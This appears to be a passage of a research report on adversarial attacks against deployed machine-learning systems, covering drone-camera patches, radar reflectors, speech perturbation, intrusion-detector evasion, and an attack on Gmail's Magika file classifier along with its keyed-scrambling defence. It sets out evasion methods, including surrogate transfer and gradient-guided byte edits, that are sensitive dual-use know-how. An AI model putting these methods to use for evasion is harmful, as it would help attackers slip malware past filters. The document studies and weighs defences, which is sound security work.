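Text-only attacks have a further difficulty because the attacker has to replace whole words or fragments and cannot adjust them slightly, as they could with pixels. Some text crafted on open language models has worked on closed ones, but the results vary widely with the models and the attacker's goal.

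### Are open models close enough?

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are nearly as capable as the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. It based this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and showed an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag was three months.

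How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

A short lag does not show that open models make good surrogates, because the index measures how well models perform, not whether they respond to the same changes in an image. Two models can answer the same number of questions correctly but make different mistakes. A developer could match a rival's score with a different encoder and different training data.

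A good surrogate does not need to be nearly as capable as its target. Jia and colleagues' five surrogates included ViT-B/32, a 2021 version of CLIP, and a vision-language model with about a billion weights. Neither comes close to GPT-5.6 Sol in general ability, yet images crafted on all five surrogates together fooled it 61.4% of the time. Even if open models fell years behind in reasoning, attackers could still use them to cause misperception as long as their encoders responded to images much as the target's does.

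## Physical, format and system constraints

Most of the attacks described so far directly altered the numbers that go into a model. A real attacker often has to alter something that a sensor or program then turns into those numbers, such as a painted surface, a sound or a stream of network traffic. The model's output may also be only one of several factors in the wider system's decision. An attacker who has the model's weights can still fail at any of these stages.

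### A Jeep seen from a drone

Zhang and colleagues tested the first of these problems with a Jeep, a drone and printed adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker can attach to an object or place near it. They gave their attacker full knowledge of three detectors, which find and label vehicles in aerial images. Two were trained on satellite images and one on drone footage of a Humvee. The researchers designed patches against each detector, using only colours that a printer can reproduce, and made one patch to work at a range of sizes.

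When they pasted the patches digitally into images from the detectors' training data, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. They then filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove past buildings and foliage and across desert. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared. Even at 100 feet, the published examples show only a partial failure, in which the detectors marked the Jeep as two objects.

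The report does not give the patches' success rate at each height. The detectors were also poorly suited to the footage, which, if anything, should have made them easier to fool. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for deserts, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

A camera's height determines how many pixels an object fills. Suppose a camera at 100 feet records 20 pixels per metre. A 5-metre vehicle is then 100 pixels long and a 1-metre patch is 20 pixels wide. At 400 feet the vehicle is 25 pixels long, which may be enough to recognise it, but the patch is only 5 pixels wide and has lost its fine detail.

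Zhang and colleagues give 250 kilometres as an example of a realistic surveillance distance, and estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. A longer lens would enlarge both the patch and the vehicle in the image, so distance alone does not determine whether the attack works. However, a detector may recognise a vehicle at image sizes where the pattern no longer works. A defender can exploit this by examining each image at several scales.

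A moving vehicle also has to stay hidden for a long time. The patch in the earlier example, which works in 99% of frames, fails about once every 3.3 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the detector would spot the vehicle about every 46 metres, which is enough to plot its route.

Attacks that use fine marks may be just as sensitive to scale. In the main tests by Gupta and colleagues, the coloured bars were 24 pixels long and 2 wide, so halving the image's resolution would leave them a single pixel wide. They do not assume that anyone could reproduce the bars on a real object, and they list more demanding physical conditions as future work. To run the same search for a real object, an attacker would have to repaint and photograph it hundreds of times, or search on a computer and hope that the result still worked on the object.

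### Reflectors and noise

Paint does little against radar, so an attacker needs other materials. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that a moving sensor collects along its path. A corner reflector, made of three metal surfaces at right angles, appears in that picture as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then simulated the effect of reflectors one foot wide. They measured mean average precision, a score that reflects how well a detector both locates and identifies objects:

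| Simulated test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

Placing a reflector on a vehicle requires no knowledge of the model's weights. The researchers tried to calculate the best positions for three reflectors, but a published search method got stuck, so they had to try every position on a few images.

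Retraining removed almost all of the attacker's gain, but the defender must first notice that someone is using reflectors. The defender probably will, because simple software can find bright spots and analysts know that these usually come from man-made objects. Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors could cover a scene completely. Retraining would not help then, because the radar would have recorded nothing of the vehicle.

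They also attacked speech recognition. Using a transcription model's weights, they altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that the model transcribed it as "continue forward", though a listener would notice no difference. On digital files, the attack could succeed every time and took about a minute of computing per second of sound. It failed after they played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, but this is weak evidence against the attack because the received signal was too noisy for the model to transcribe even unaltered speech.

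Simpler alterations hid a speaker's identity better than the gradient attack did. A speaker-identification model was right 82% of the time on ordinary Mandarin recordings, 70% on recordings altered by the gradient attack, 56% on recordings with added static, and 32% on recordings whose sampling rate was lowered by 10%, a change people could not hear. The comparison is unfair to the gradient attack, which was designed to cause transcription errors. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack built for speaker recognition, which succeeded 70% to 100% of the time over the air and 34% to 68% of the time by transfer. They caution that researchers usually run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

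### An attacker who controls the view

The Jeep's driver could not choose where the drone flew. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with much more control, who drives in front of a self-driving car in a vehicle with a large screen on the back. The attacker aims to lead the car to a different destination while it continues to drive normally.

The attacker first computes a collection of patches, each of which makes the car turn by a certain amount or go straight on. Each patch has to work in varied conditions, so the attacker looks for the patch δ that solves

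min over δ of [ max over c of L(δ, c) ].

Here c is a limited change to the background or the navigation signals, and L measures how far the car's planned path is from the one the attacker wants. The inner step finds the conditions in which the patch works worst, and the outer step improves the patch for those conditions.

On the road, a rear-facing camera shows the attacker how the car responds. If the car does not turn sharply enough, the screen switches to a stronger patch. A single failure therefore matters much less than it does for a vehicle hiding from a drone, because the attacker only has to correct the error before the car returns to its route.

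In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack brought the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes (87%). Sun and colleagues report high success against two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, and conclude that the patches transfer well. Their physical test used DonkeyCar, a model-car platform, so the results do not show how a full-size car would behave in traffic.

The study considers attackers with and without the driving model's weights, and assumes that an attacker who knows the car's make and model could obtain them. In practice, the attacker may still have to buy the same car and take it apart to get the weights. The attack also depends on the car steering mainly by camera. Separately checking the car's position against the passenger's booked route could raise an alarm even if the patches fooled the driving model.

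More sensors make an attack harder, since a printed patch does not fool radar, but only if the software combines their readings sensibly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. Nobody had attacked the car, which had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

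A majority vote would not have helped, because two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. Uber later changed the software to keep the history of an object's positions when its classification changes. That change should also make the system harder to attack, because an attacker who can only make the classification fluctuate would no longer erase that history.

### The steps before the model

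Software usually prepares an input before the model receives it, and an attacker who has the model's weights may not know how. A face-recognition system, for example, first uses a detector to find the face and crop the picture around it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this step matters for three attacks that people could use to stop software from recognising them in their own photographs. The attacker always had the exact recognition model, ArcFace, but not always the right face detector.

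The table gives the success rates of one attack, LowKey, for two detectors that the attacker might have used and four arrangements in the target system:

| Detector used for crafting | Target uses the same one | Target uses RetinaFace | Target uses Dlib | Target uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 96% | 66% |
| Centerface | 100% | 53% | 80% | 22% |

An attacker who had the right weights but the wrong detector could therefore lose up to 78 percentage points. The resizing method made little difference.

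The attacker can recover much of this loss by averaging the attack over a variety of crops and resizing methods. When Croft and colleagues did this, LowKey's success against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90% for an attacker who would otherwise have used MTCNN. The attacker drew these crops from the same software library that supplied the target's detectors, though, so the gain might be smaller against a detector the attacker had never seen.

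Even when the attacker knew the right detector, the altered pixels shifted the detector's crop slightly away from the position the attack had been tuned for. With LowKey, this raised the similarity between the original and altered faces from −0.58 to −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is still low, so the attack would probably have worked, but by a smaller margin. The success rates in the table do not include this effect.

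### Traffic that must still work

Changes to an image can be arbitrary as long as people still recognise it. Someone attacking a network has to send traffic that computers will accept and that still does the intended harm. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy point out that many experiments skip this problem by altering the detector's measurements directly. A real attacker has to find a change a to the packets x so that

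f(φ(a(x))) = "harmless",

where φ turns packets into measurements and a must leave the attack working. The weights of f show which measurements to change, but there may be no usable packets that produce those changes.

Suppose a detector measures the number of packets, their average size and the total number of bytes. Following the gradient may mean increasing the first two while reducing the total, which is arithmetically impossible. Real detectors use dozens of measurements that are linked in similar ways. Some of these measurements depend on the target's replies, which the attacker does not control. If the attacker writes a false length into a packet's header, the receiving computer will discard the packet. Changing the packet's contents can ruin the intrusion itself, for instance by breaking the database command that the intruder is trying to inject.

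Malware authors face the same restriction, which is why Biggio and colleagues' attacker could only add keywords to a PDF.

Outsiders also seldom know which measurements a detector uses. They can guess from public research datasets, but a defender can choose measurements that are hard for an attacker to change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, by the same researchers, compared about 2,200 configurations and found that smaller networks with fewer inputs were generally harder to fool, even for an attacker with the weights. However, the simplest network's recall, the share of malicious traffic it caught, was 99.9% with 30 inputs but only 94.7% with 12. Some configurations were also easier to attack with 12 inputs than with 30.

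The strongest objections to the claim that these attacks are impractical come from three studies that elShehaby and Matrawy themselves discuss:

| Study | What the attacker does | Main weakness, according to elShehaby and Matrawy |
|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and co-authors, 2024 | Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets, with no knowledge of the detector | Padding sometimes has no effect or makes the traffic easier to detect |
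| Ennaji and co-authors, 2025 | Infers the detector's reactions from response times, processor use and lost packets | These signals are unreliable, and collecting them takes a long time |
| Debicha and co-authors, 2023 | Trains a surrogate on traffic seen by infected machines, then changes the duration, packet count and number of bytes | The attacker is assumed to have half of the target's training data |

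None of these attacks needs the target's weights, and all three are meant to keep the malicious traffic working. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that such attacks could do serious damage, so they are mainly criticizing the assumptions in most published experiments.

The claim that outsiders get no feedback is true of a system that only raises alerts. If the company automatically blocks suspicious connections, an intruder who controls an infected machine can see which ones get through. But each blocked connection may reveal the infected machine, which limits how many the intruder can test.

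### How retraining ages an attack

Companies retrain intrusion detectors because ordinary traffic changes, and this can make stolen weights out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on traffic recorded in 2018 and attacked them with projected gradient descent, using the exact weights. They then retrained the detectors each day on a mixture of old and new traffic, without adversarial examples, and attacked them again using the original gradients. The table shows the share of malicious traffic that each detector missed, calculated from the reported recall:

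| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | Gradients one day old | Gradients two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

One day of retraining removed most of the attacker's advantage, but the fully connected network still missed more than 10% of the malicious traffic. A second day of retraining brought no further improvement.

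This is hard to reconcile with RAND's image experiment, in which an attacker who trained a new network with the target's architecture and data kept almost all of the white-box effect. Retraining also produces a new model for the same task, so old attacks should often transfer to it. The linear detector's complete recovery is especially surprising, because the same changes should fool two linear models with similar weights. Perhaps the measurements overlap so much that models can reach the same accuracy with very different weights, or perhaps the new day's traffic changed which measurements were useful.

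The experiment covered three days of one dataset and altered the measurements directly, so it does not show how quickly a real attack would lose effectiveness. The attacker also did not try to make the old attack transfer, for example by averaging gradients over several models. Random padding should not lose effectiveness in this way, because it never depended on the weights. Retraining can even help an attacker, because an update sometimes makes a model misclassify inputs it previously classified correctly.

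### What the weights cannot fix

Having the weights helps an attacker only with problems that come from not knowing how the model will respond:

| Constraint | Attacker with the weights | Attacker using transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor cannot resolve the change, or noise drowns it out | Fails | Fails |
| The file or traffic must keep working | Has fewer changes to choose from | Has the same limited choice, and knows less about which will work |
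| Other sensors or later frames give a second look | Has to fool those too | Has to fool those too |
| Unknown cropping or measurements | Can fail badly unless the attacker also has the surrounding software | Can fail badly, but can prepare for several possibilities |
| Frequent retraining | Needs a fresh copy or becomes a transfer attacker | Loses less, having never relied on the exact weights |

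The first three constraints stop both white-box and transfer attacks. Unknown preparation steps mainly hurt transfer attacks, because an attacker who takes the weights from a product will often get the surrounding code too. Retraining most hurts an attacker who has obtained the weights.

An attacker who relies on transfer has to overcome both imperfect transfer and real-world constraints. Suppose half of the examples that work digitally still work after being printed and photographed, and a fifth transfer to the target. If the two losses are independent, an attack that always works on the surrogate's digital images will succeed 10% of the time in the real world, compared with 50% for an attacker who has the target's weights.

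## Gmail's file-type classifier, attacked and defended

Gmail's malware filter is one of the few working systems on which researchers have measured both white-box and transfer attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind attacked the part of the filter that chooses which scanner examines each file. They got a malicious file through the live service, compared six defenses, and helped Google's engineers install the one that worked best.

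### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Running every scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first compares a file with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. One of the tools it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network of a few megabytes. According to Google's public code page for *Magika*, it processes hundreds of billions of files a week for Gmail, Google Drive and the web-safety service Safe Browsing.

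The version of the classifier that Nasr and colleagues attacked reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large it is: 512 each from the start, middle and end. From these it calculates a probability for each of 113 file types. On ordinary files it does better than older tools that follow fixed rules. Its developers estimate in *Magika* (2024) that it sends several million Microsoft Office files a day to specialised scanners that would not otherwise have examined them.

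Magika's developers never claimed that it could withstand an attacker, and they invited outsiders to send them adversarial examples. But once Gmail relied on Magika to choose which scanner checks a file, Magika's mistakes became a security problem. An attacker who gets Magika to misclassify a PDF may keep it from ever reaching the PDF scanner, which would be much harder to fool.

Google had also published Magika's weights. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail was running the published version, so they sent several files through Gmail and compared the results with the public model's. They therefore needed only to download the model and send a few emails to get white-box access.

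### Five bytes, or thirteen

A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount, the way image attacks change a pixel's brightness. Nasr and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers had developed for attacking language models with text. In each round, the attacker uses the gradient to find the bytes likely to matter most, tries many replacements for them, runs the model on each altered file and keeps the single change that most increases the model's error. Testing more replacements per round improved the attack up to about 8,000, after which the gains diminished.

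The researchers ran this search on 1,130 files, ten of each type, and at first ignored whether the altered files would still open. Magika misclassified more than half of them after fewer than three byte changes, 90% after five, and nearly all after ten. Magika reads only a small part of a large file, so five bytes are 0.3% of its input even when the file is several megabytes.

So that the altered files would still open in the right program, the researchers then changed only the parts that the program ignores, such as comments and descriptive text. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript. Thirteen changes were enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases, and without a limit on changes the attack always worked. Office files needed the most changes.

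Keeping the file working raises the number of bytes an attacker must change from five to thirteen, but this comparison is rough because the first figure covers 113 file types and the second only seven. Either way, few bytes need to change. An attacker has little freedom to alter network traffic, but most common binary formats allow more than 1,000 harmless changes in their first 2,048 bytes.

Both 90% figures measure how often Magika misclassified files, not how often malware got through. The 1,130 files were random examples of each type rather than malware. Some mistakes would be useless to an attacker. If Magika mistook a Word document for a spreadsheet, for example, an Office scanner might still examine it. Nasr and colleagues confirmed that files remained malicious only for the files in their demonstration.

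### One malicious PDF

To demonstrate the attack, the researchers successfully emailed a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, with permission from the Gmail team. This required more than fooling Magika. Gmail immediately blocks files ending in .exe and appears to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's classification, so the researchers removed the extension. They also chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and altered it to fool older file-type tools as well as Magika.

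A single delivery proves that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also don't report a separate test in which the same PDF had no extension but Magika still identified it correctly, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from fooling Magika. The slides of *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* describe other layers of defense in Gmail, including several scanners, a decision engine that combines their results, and sandboxes for examining suspicious files in isolation.

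Removing the extension also makes the file less useful to the attacker. The altered PDF still opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can work out a file's type from its contents, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the extension back.

### Giving Gmail a private model

The obvious response was for Gmail to stop running the public weights. The researchers assumed that an attacker would still know Magika's design and training code, could collect similar data, and would know how the defence worked, apart from any random choices or secret keys. They trained surrogates on data drawn from a collection of 20 million files. The table shows how each defence affected transfer attacks and Magika's accuracy on ordinary files, which was 99% before any defence.

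| Defence | Attacker with one surrogate | Attacker with many surrogates | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new random seed | 35% success at 10 bytes | Success close to a white-box attack | Little |
| Different architecture | Lower success than with the same architecture | Higher success, but not guaranteed | Little |
| Reading different bytes of the file | Much lower success | Over 90% success | Little |
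| Adversarial training | Resists changes up to the training budget; nearly 100% success above it | No figure given | Falls to 97% for a 10-byte budget and below 90% for 15 |
| Making public and private gradients dissimilar | Lower success | Success recovers sharply | Little |
| Scrambling the input with a secret key | No figure given | 20% success at 50 bytes, with 512 surrogates | Small fall |

Retraining the same network from a different random starting point cuts the attack's success rate to 35%, from at least 90% with white-box access. But an attacker can respond by training more surrogate models and looking for changes that fool them all. Even one extra surrogate helped noticeably. Magika is a small model, so imitating it is much easier than imitating a large commercial one.

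Changing the architecture helped more against an attacker who had only the released model. The researchers then trained surrogates with one to four convolutional layers, one to four fully connected layers, and different filter sizes, and required each to reach at least 95% accuracy. Attacks on this mixed group transferred better than attacks on one model, but still could not guarantee success.

The defender can also keep secret which parts of the file the private model reads. The researchers moved the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. This greatly reduced transfer from a single surrogate, but the new segments still overlap a good deal with the original ones. For example, a 512-byte segment that starts 100 bytes later still contains 412 of the original bytes. With up to 4,096 surrogates, built on different guesses of the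 positions, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Probing the private model with test files narrowed down the positions, so the attacker needed fewer surrogates.

For adversarial training, the researchers altered files to fool the public model and trained the private one to classify them correctly. The resulting loss of accuracy would matter at Google's scale. On 100 billion files, a fall from 99% to 97% would mean 2 billion more mistakes, if real traffic resembled the test set. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time. An attacker could also train surrogate models the same way.

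### Pulling the gradients apart

*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) proposed a defence for companies that publish a smaller version of a private model, for instance to run on phones. In tests on 19 neural networks, the large model was up to 100 times more vulnerable when the attacker had the small one. Vulnerability rose with the similarity between the two models, so the defence trains the public model to be less like the private one.

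Nasr and colleagues applied this idea to the gradients. They trained the public model for ten further passes through the data to minimise

classification loss + λ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the public and private models' gradients for the same file, and λ sets how much weight to give to separating them. Since cos θ is roughly the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer, reducing it from 0.30 to 0.05 would remove about five-sixths of a transferred attack's effect. The ideal value is zero. If the gradients pointed in opposite directions, an attacker who knew this could simply reverse the change.

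The public model stayed accurate and became a worse surrogate. But the defender can separate the private model only from models it trains itself. The attacker used the same procedure to make more versions of the public model and attacked them together. The number of byte changes needed for 90% success dropped sharply as the attacker added versions.

### Scrambling the input

The defence that Google adopted combines dissimilar models with secret preprocessing. Before the private model reads a file's 1,536 bytes, the software divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key. If S is the scrambling step and K the key, the model computes

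f(S(x, K))

instead of f(x). The defender trains the model on scrambled files, so it learns to recognise file types in that form. The public model still reads ordinary bytes.

The scrambling comes from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common encryption method that repeatedly substitutes and mixes bytes. In an invented example, changing a byte from 65 to 66 changes one of the model's inputs from 17 to 203 under one key and from 90 to 88 under another. An attacker without the key cannot tell which change will reach the model. A guess at where the model reads a file is often nearly correct, but a nearly correct key may produce a completely different result.

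Nasr and colleagues used one round of AES scrambling. Full AES uses at least ten, which would hide the patterns the model needs. In a standard round, changing one byte affects only four of the 16 bytes in its block, but after two rounds it affects all 16. Accuracy fell considerably as they added rounds, and it also fell when the scrambling of each block depended on the blocks before it. When each block is scrambled separately, identical blocks still match afterwards, which probably helps the model recognise common headers and other repeated text.

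One round of encryption would be very weak if an attacker could see the scrambled bytes, but here only the model receives them. The encryption added less than a microsecond to the roughly five milliseconds Magika takes to identify a file.

To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 surrogate models with different keys and random seeds, then looked for changes that fooled them all. Even with 50 byte changes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Without the defence, a white-box attacker needed five changes to succeed 90% of the time.

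But attackers could exceed the 20% figure by making more than 50 changes to their malware. With enough changes, even random ones fooled the defended model. Nasr and colleagues suggest that some errors after large changes are ordinary misclassifications rather than successful transfers, but an attacker would benefit either way. The researchers also tested the two defences unequally, using up to 4,096 surrogates against the hidden segments and only 512 against the secret key.

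### What a secret key cannot do

An attacker who steals both the private weights and the key can compute gradients again. Attacks crafted on unrelated models might still transfer. Nasr and colleagues claim only that the public version of Magika no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

An attacker who can send enough queries does not need the key, because the service scrambles every input itself. Earlier work on images had the same weakness. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed scrambling blocks of an image with a secret key, and tested this against attackers who guessed up to 30 keys. But *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that earlier models of this kind resisted white-box attacks but not black-box ones. It proposes choosing at random among several models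 with different keys, and reports that this resisted both kinds of attack on standard photographs.

Anyone can open a Gmail account and see whether a file arrives, which gives an attacker some feedback. But an attacker who sends a long series of malicious attachments could lose many accounts.

Nasr and colleagues don't know whether their defence would work well elsewhere. They think Magika tolerates the scrambling because file types differ so much from one another. A model that must detect a faint tumour in a scan depends on subtler patterns, and even one round of scrambling might destroy them.

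They report that none of their attacks still works on Gmail. Little follow-up has been published, and no outside test of the keyed defence seems to have appeared by October 2026. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) announced support for more than 200 file types and a faster engine but did not discuss adversarial attacks. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) proposes a text-file classifier that it presents as faster and more accurate than Magika.

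### The sceptics' case after Gmail

Outsiders had the exact weights of a file-type classifier that helped protect Gmail, one of the world's largest email services. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that attackers can't realistically get a deployed model's weights. The case also weakens the argument that gradient attacks aren't worth the effort, since the attacker could avoid a specialised scanner by changing a few bytes.

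In *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats* (October 2025), the security researcher Philippe Lagadec describes a much simpler edit that needs neither gradients nor weights. It made Magika label all of the more than 1,000 malicious PowerShell and JavaScript files he tested as plain text. He attributes this to Magika's basic design, so a secret key might not prevent it. But he tested the public tool, not Gmail, and only on scripts, which are harder to identify than PDFs.

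In a public malware collection, Lagadec also found a slightly malformed malicious PDF that Magika identified as a digital certificate. Its creator may not have had Magika in mind. Lagadec proposes starting with the file's extension, which operating systems normally use to decide which program opens a file, and then checking whether the contents match. Gmail already seemed to do something similar for PDFs, which is why the researchers had to remove the extension.

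The researchers behind the Gmail attack worked for Google or its sister laboratory, got their test files from Magika's developers, and withheld the attack code so that criminals could not use it. Their attack is therefore not evidence that criminals compute gradients. Criminals were still getting past email filters by other means in 2026. *Fake Voicemail SVG Attachments Fuel Large-Scale Phishing Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes more than 26,000 messages sent to 5,527 organisations with SVG image attachments posing as voicemail.

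Nasr and colleagues expect to find similar weaknesses in other products, because companies now build machine-learning models into tools that do not appear to use them. A security team that thinks of its product as a malware scanner may never test the small model that determines which files get scanned.

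## Choosing which defences to pay for

Google scrambles Magika's input, which adds less than a microsecond per file and slightly reduces accuracy. Few companies will find a defence with such small drawbacks. Adversarial training, the best-tested way to harden a model, usually makes it perform worse on ordinary inputs, which affects customers every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Raff and colleagues built their break-even model to work out when that trade-off is worthwhile.

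### The break-even point

Suppose the ordinary model is right about a share A of its inputs, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Hardening lowers accuracy by z. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error on an attacker's input costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. Attacks have no special effect on the hardened model, which errs on those inputs only as often as on any others. Leaving out training costs, the two models cost the same when

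c_n(1−p)(1−A) + c_a·p = c_n(1−p)(1−A+z) + c_a·p(1−A+z).

The left side is the ordinary model's average cost per input, and the right side is the hardened model's. Cancelling the common term and collecting everything that contains z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = p·c_a·A / [c_n(1−p) + c_a·p].

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = p·A. With A at 95% and p at 1%, hardening may lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error on an attacker's input costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the company can accept a drop in accuracy of 0.95/1.99, or 47.7 percentage points.

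The paper's next two equations contain slips, which also appear in Raff and colleagues' 2023 preprint. One lacks a z after c_n, and the other has a minus sign where the first equation requires a plus. The slips don't affect the results stated for equal costs, which follow from the corrected equations. But the paper's remark that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate contradicts the formula, in which the acceptable loss rises with A. An inaccurate model would have misjudged many of the attacker's inputs anyway, so hardening it helps less.

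The 47.7 points cannot be taken literally, because the model assumes that c_n stays constant. A filter that is wrong more often than right would lose its customers long before it reached break-even, which would change c_n. The model also treats all ordinary errors alike, although a blocked invoice and a delivered advertisement do different amounts of harm.

### When only some attacks succeed

The assumption that every attack succeeds is deliberately pessimistic. Raff and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 study by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with perfect knowledge.

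Their equations have no term for this, but it is easy to add one. Let t be the share of attacks that succeed among inputs the ordinary model would otherwise have judged correctly. The ordinary model's error rate on attackers' inputs is then 1 − A + t·A instead of 1, and the acceptable loss becomes

z = t·p·c_a·A / [c_n(1−p) + c_a·p].

The acceptable loss is therefore proportional to t. The table keeps A at 95%:

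| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an adversarial error, relative to an ordinary one | Acceptable loss if all attacks succeed (points) | Acceptable loss if 33% succeed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 47.7 | 15.8 |

The result depends mainly on p multiplied by c_a, so it barely changes if there are ten times as many attacks and each costs a tenth as much.

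Hardened models also fail sometimes. If r is the success rate against the hardened model, measured in the same way, the acceptable loss is

z = (t − r)·p·c_a·A / [c_n(1−p) + c_a·p(1−r)].

In Shapira and colleagues' face-recognition tests, an attacker with access to the model's weights succeeded on 62% of pairs against the ordinary model and 50% against the hardened one. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the cost ratio is 100, the acceptable loss would be 7.7 points, compared with 29.6 if the hardened model had resisted every attack. Both success rates have to come from the same kind of attacker, because comparing a transfer rate for the ordinary model with a white-box rate for the hardened one would make hardening look useless.

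### Which numbers are guesses

A company can measure some of these inputs, but others are close to guesswork:

| Input | How to find it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary accuracy | Test on recent, correctly labelled inputs | Good |
| z, accuracy lost | Train a hardened version and test it | Good, but the company must pay for the training first |
| t and r, success rates | Attack both versions | Fair; depends on the attacks chosen |
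| c_n, cost of an ordinary error | Complaints, refunds and staff time | Fair |
| c_a, cost of an adversarial error | Past fraud, or an estimate of the worst case | Poor; could be wrong by a factor of ten |
| p, share of inputs that are attacks | Random audits | A guess until someone looks |

Published attacks are a poor substitute for testing t directly. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but could not reproduce others, and they suspect that some published results were cherry-picked.

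To estimate p, Raff and colleagues recommend that companies carefully check a random sample of predictions, whether or not they expect attacks. By a standard rule of thumb, if reviewers check n random inputs and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean checks put p below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. At a cost ratio of 100, going from 1% to 0.1% lowers the acceptable loss from 47.7 points to 8.6, which could settle whether to harden the model at all.

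The rule works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack. It also relies on past data, and p can rise suddenly if someone publishes a ready-made attack, as Skylight Cyber did against Cylance.

### The price of training

Raff and colleagues call the extra cost of a hardened model D and add it to the hardened side of the equation. The other terms are costs per prediction, so D must be divided by the number of predictions the model will make before it is replaced.

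Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, an adversarial one costs $100, attacks make up 1% of inputs and a third of them succeed. If hardening the model lowers its accuracy by 11 points, it still saves about $94,600 per million predictions. Raff and colleagues say that adversarial training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. For a model that ordinarily costs $100,000 to train, a company would need between about 105 million and 1.1 billion predictions to recover the extra training cost.

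That multiple looks high for standard adversarial training. An attack with ten gradient steps needs ten extra passes through the network for each batch of training data, so training should take about eleven times as long. The company would then break even after about 11 million predictions. Larger networks, extra data and repeated tuning could raise the multiple. A company that retrains every quarter has to recover the cost every quarter.

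Skilled staff may be harder to find than computing time. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign people to build hardened models.

### What adversarial training delivers

RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, the set of attacks used in the deepfake study. Each score is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when the attacker has its weights.

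*Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces several entries from March 2026 for CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255. A 2021 model by Gowal and colleagues got 88.74% of ordinary photographs right and 66.10% of attacked ones. A 2023 model by Xu and colleagues did better on ordinary photographs, at 93.69%, but slightly worse under attack, at 63.89%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, gives higher scores under attack, 71.1% and 70.7%, for two other models from 2023. Even these models misclassify more than a quarter of the attacked photographs, which are small and belong to only ten classes.

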